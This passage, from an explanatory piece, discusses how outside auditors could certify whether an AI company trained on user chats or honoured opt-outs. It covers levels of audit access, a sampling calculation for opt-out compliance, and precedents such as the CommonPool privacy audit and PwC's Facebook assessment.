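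| OpenAI must repay what it gained from those chats | Use, and a benefit to the company | Possibly, to set the amount |
| A company trained on a chat despite an opt-out | Use of that chat | No |
| A company owes a user for an idea that improved its model | Use, and an effect on the model | Yes |

The repayment claim would concern the influence of the whole group's chats. That is easier to measure than the influence of one child's, because the company could retrain a smaller model without any minors' chats and compare the two versions. OpenAI could answer that the benefit was small, or that other data would have served equally well. The plaintiffs could instead base the amount on the price of a licence for similar data, which would avoid the question of influence.

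### What outside auditors can certify

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the company lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. It distinguishes access to the model's inner workings from access to surrounding material such as data, code and documentation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. The levels are meant for safety and security audits, but an audit of training data could use a similar scale.

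| Access | What it can show about the company's process | What it can show about one chat |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Whether the model learned facts planted by many users | Use, in the rare case of a long and distinctive reproduction |
| Weights | How much the model reveals about known training chats | A reliable loss, which seldom settles the matter |
| Training data and logs | How many examples lacked permission | Whether the chat, or a recorded derivative, was used |
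| Data, training code and computing power | The effect of removing a group of chats | An estimate of influence, with a margin of error |
| Staff | Exceptions and copies missing from the records | Where else to search |

Staff interviews can reveal uses of chat data that an auditor would not find by searching the official datasets. For example, an engineer may remember that a team copied a month of chats for an experiment.

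Auditors have examined public data thoroughly. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found thousands of images of identity documents and of people's faces that the dataset's automatic blurring had missed. They also matched many of the CVs they found to real people online. Access to the data let them point to a particular person's document, which tests on a trained model can rarely do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable audit of the user conversations in a commercial chatbot's training data.

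Such an audit could test whether a company honours opt-outs without planting facts, which the randomised test with teams of users would require. The auditor could take 3,000 random conversations from users who had opted out and search the training data for them. If a share p of such conversations had entered training, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. If the search found no matches, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations had entered training.

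If the company selects only one chat in 10,000 for training, it could ignore every opt-out and still pass this test about 74% of the time. The auditor should sample from the training data instead. If a fifth of all chats come from users who opted out, a company that ignored the setting would have about 600 such chats among 3,000 random training examples. Finding none would be excellent evidence that the setting works. But a training set of a million chats could still contain up to about 1,000 from users who opted out, so the auditor couldn't promise any particular user that their chats were excluded.

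This better test requires a provenance log that records the permission for each training example. The log needn't name users, but the auditor would have to check some entries against account records before the company separates the chats from the accounts. The auditor would also have to exclude from the certificate any synthetic examples that the log doesn't trace to their source chats.

A certificate can also be wrong because the auditor examined the wrong things. An FTC settlement required Facebook to have an outside firm assess its privacy controls. The firm, PwC, concluded that the controls had worked effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. But Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed data on Facebook users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and the assessment gave the public no warning. An audit of opt-outs could fail in the same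 way if it covered the main training pipeline but missed the team that builds safety models.

An auditor with access to the data can give one person a more definite answer than a percentage. The inventor of the heron rule could supply the chat, and the auditor could search every dataset used for a given model, including records of synthetic data. A careful auditor would specify the model, datasets, date and search method in the certificate. The auditor might certify that the chat itself was absent but that the company had trained the model on 300 conversations generated from it. To certify that those conversations changed the model's answers, the auditor would need the company to retrain the model without them.
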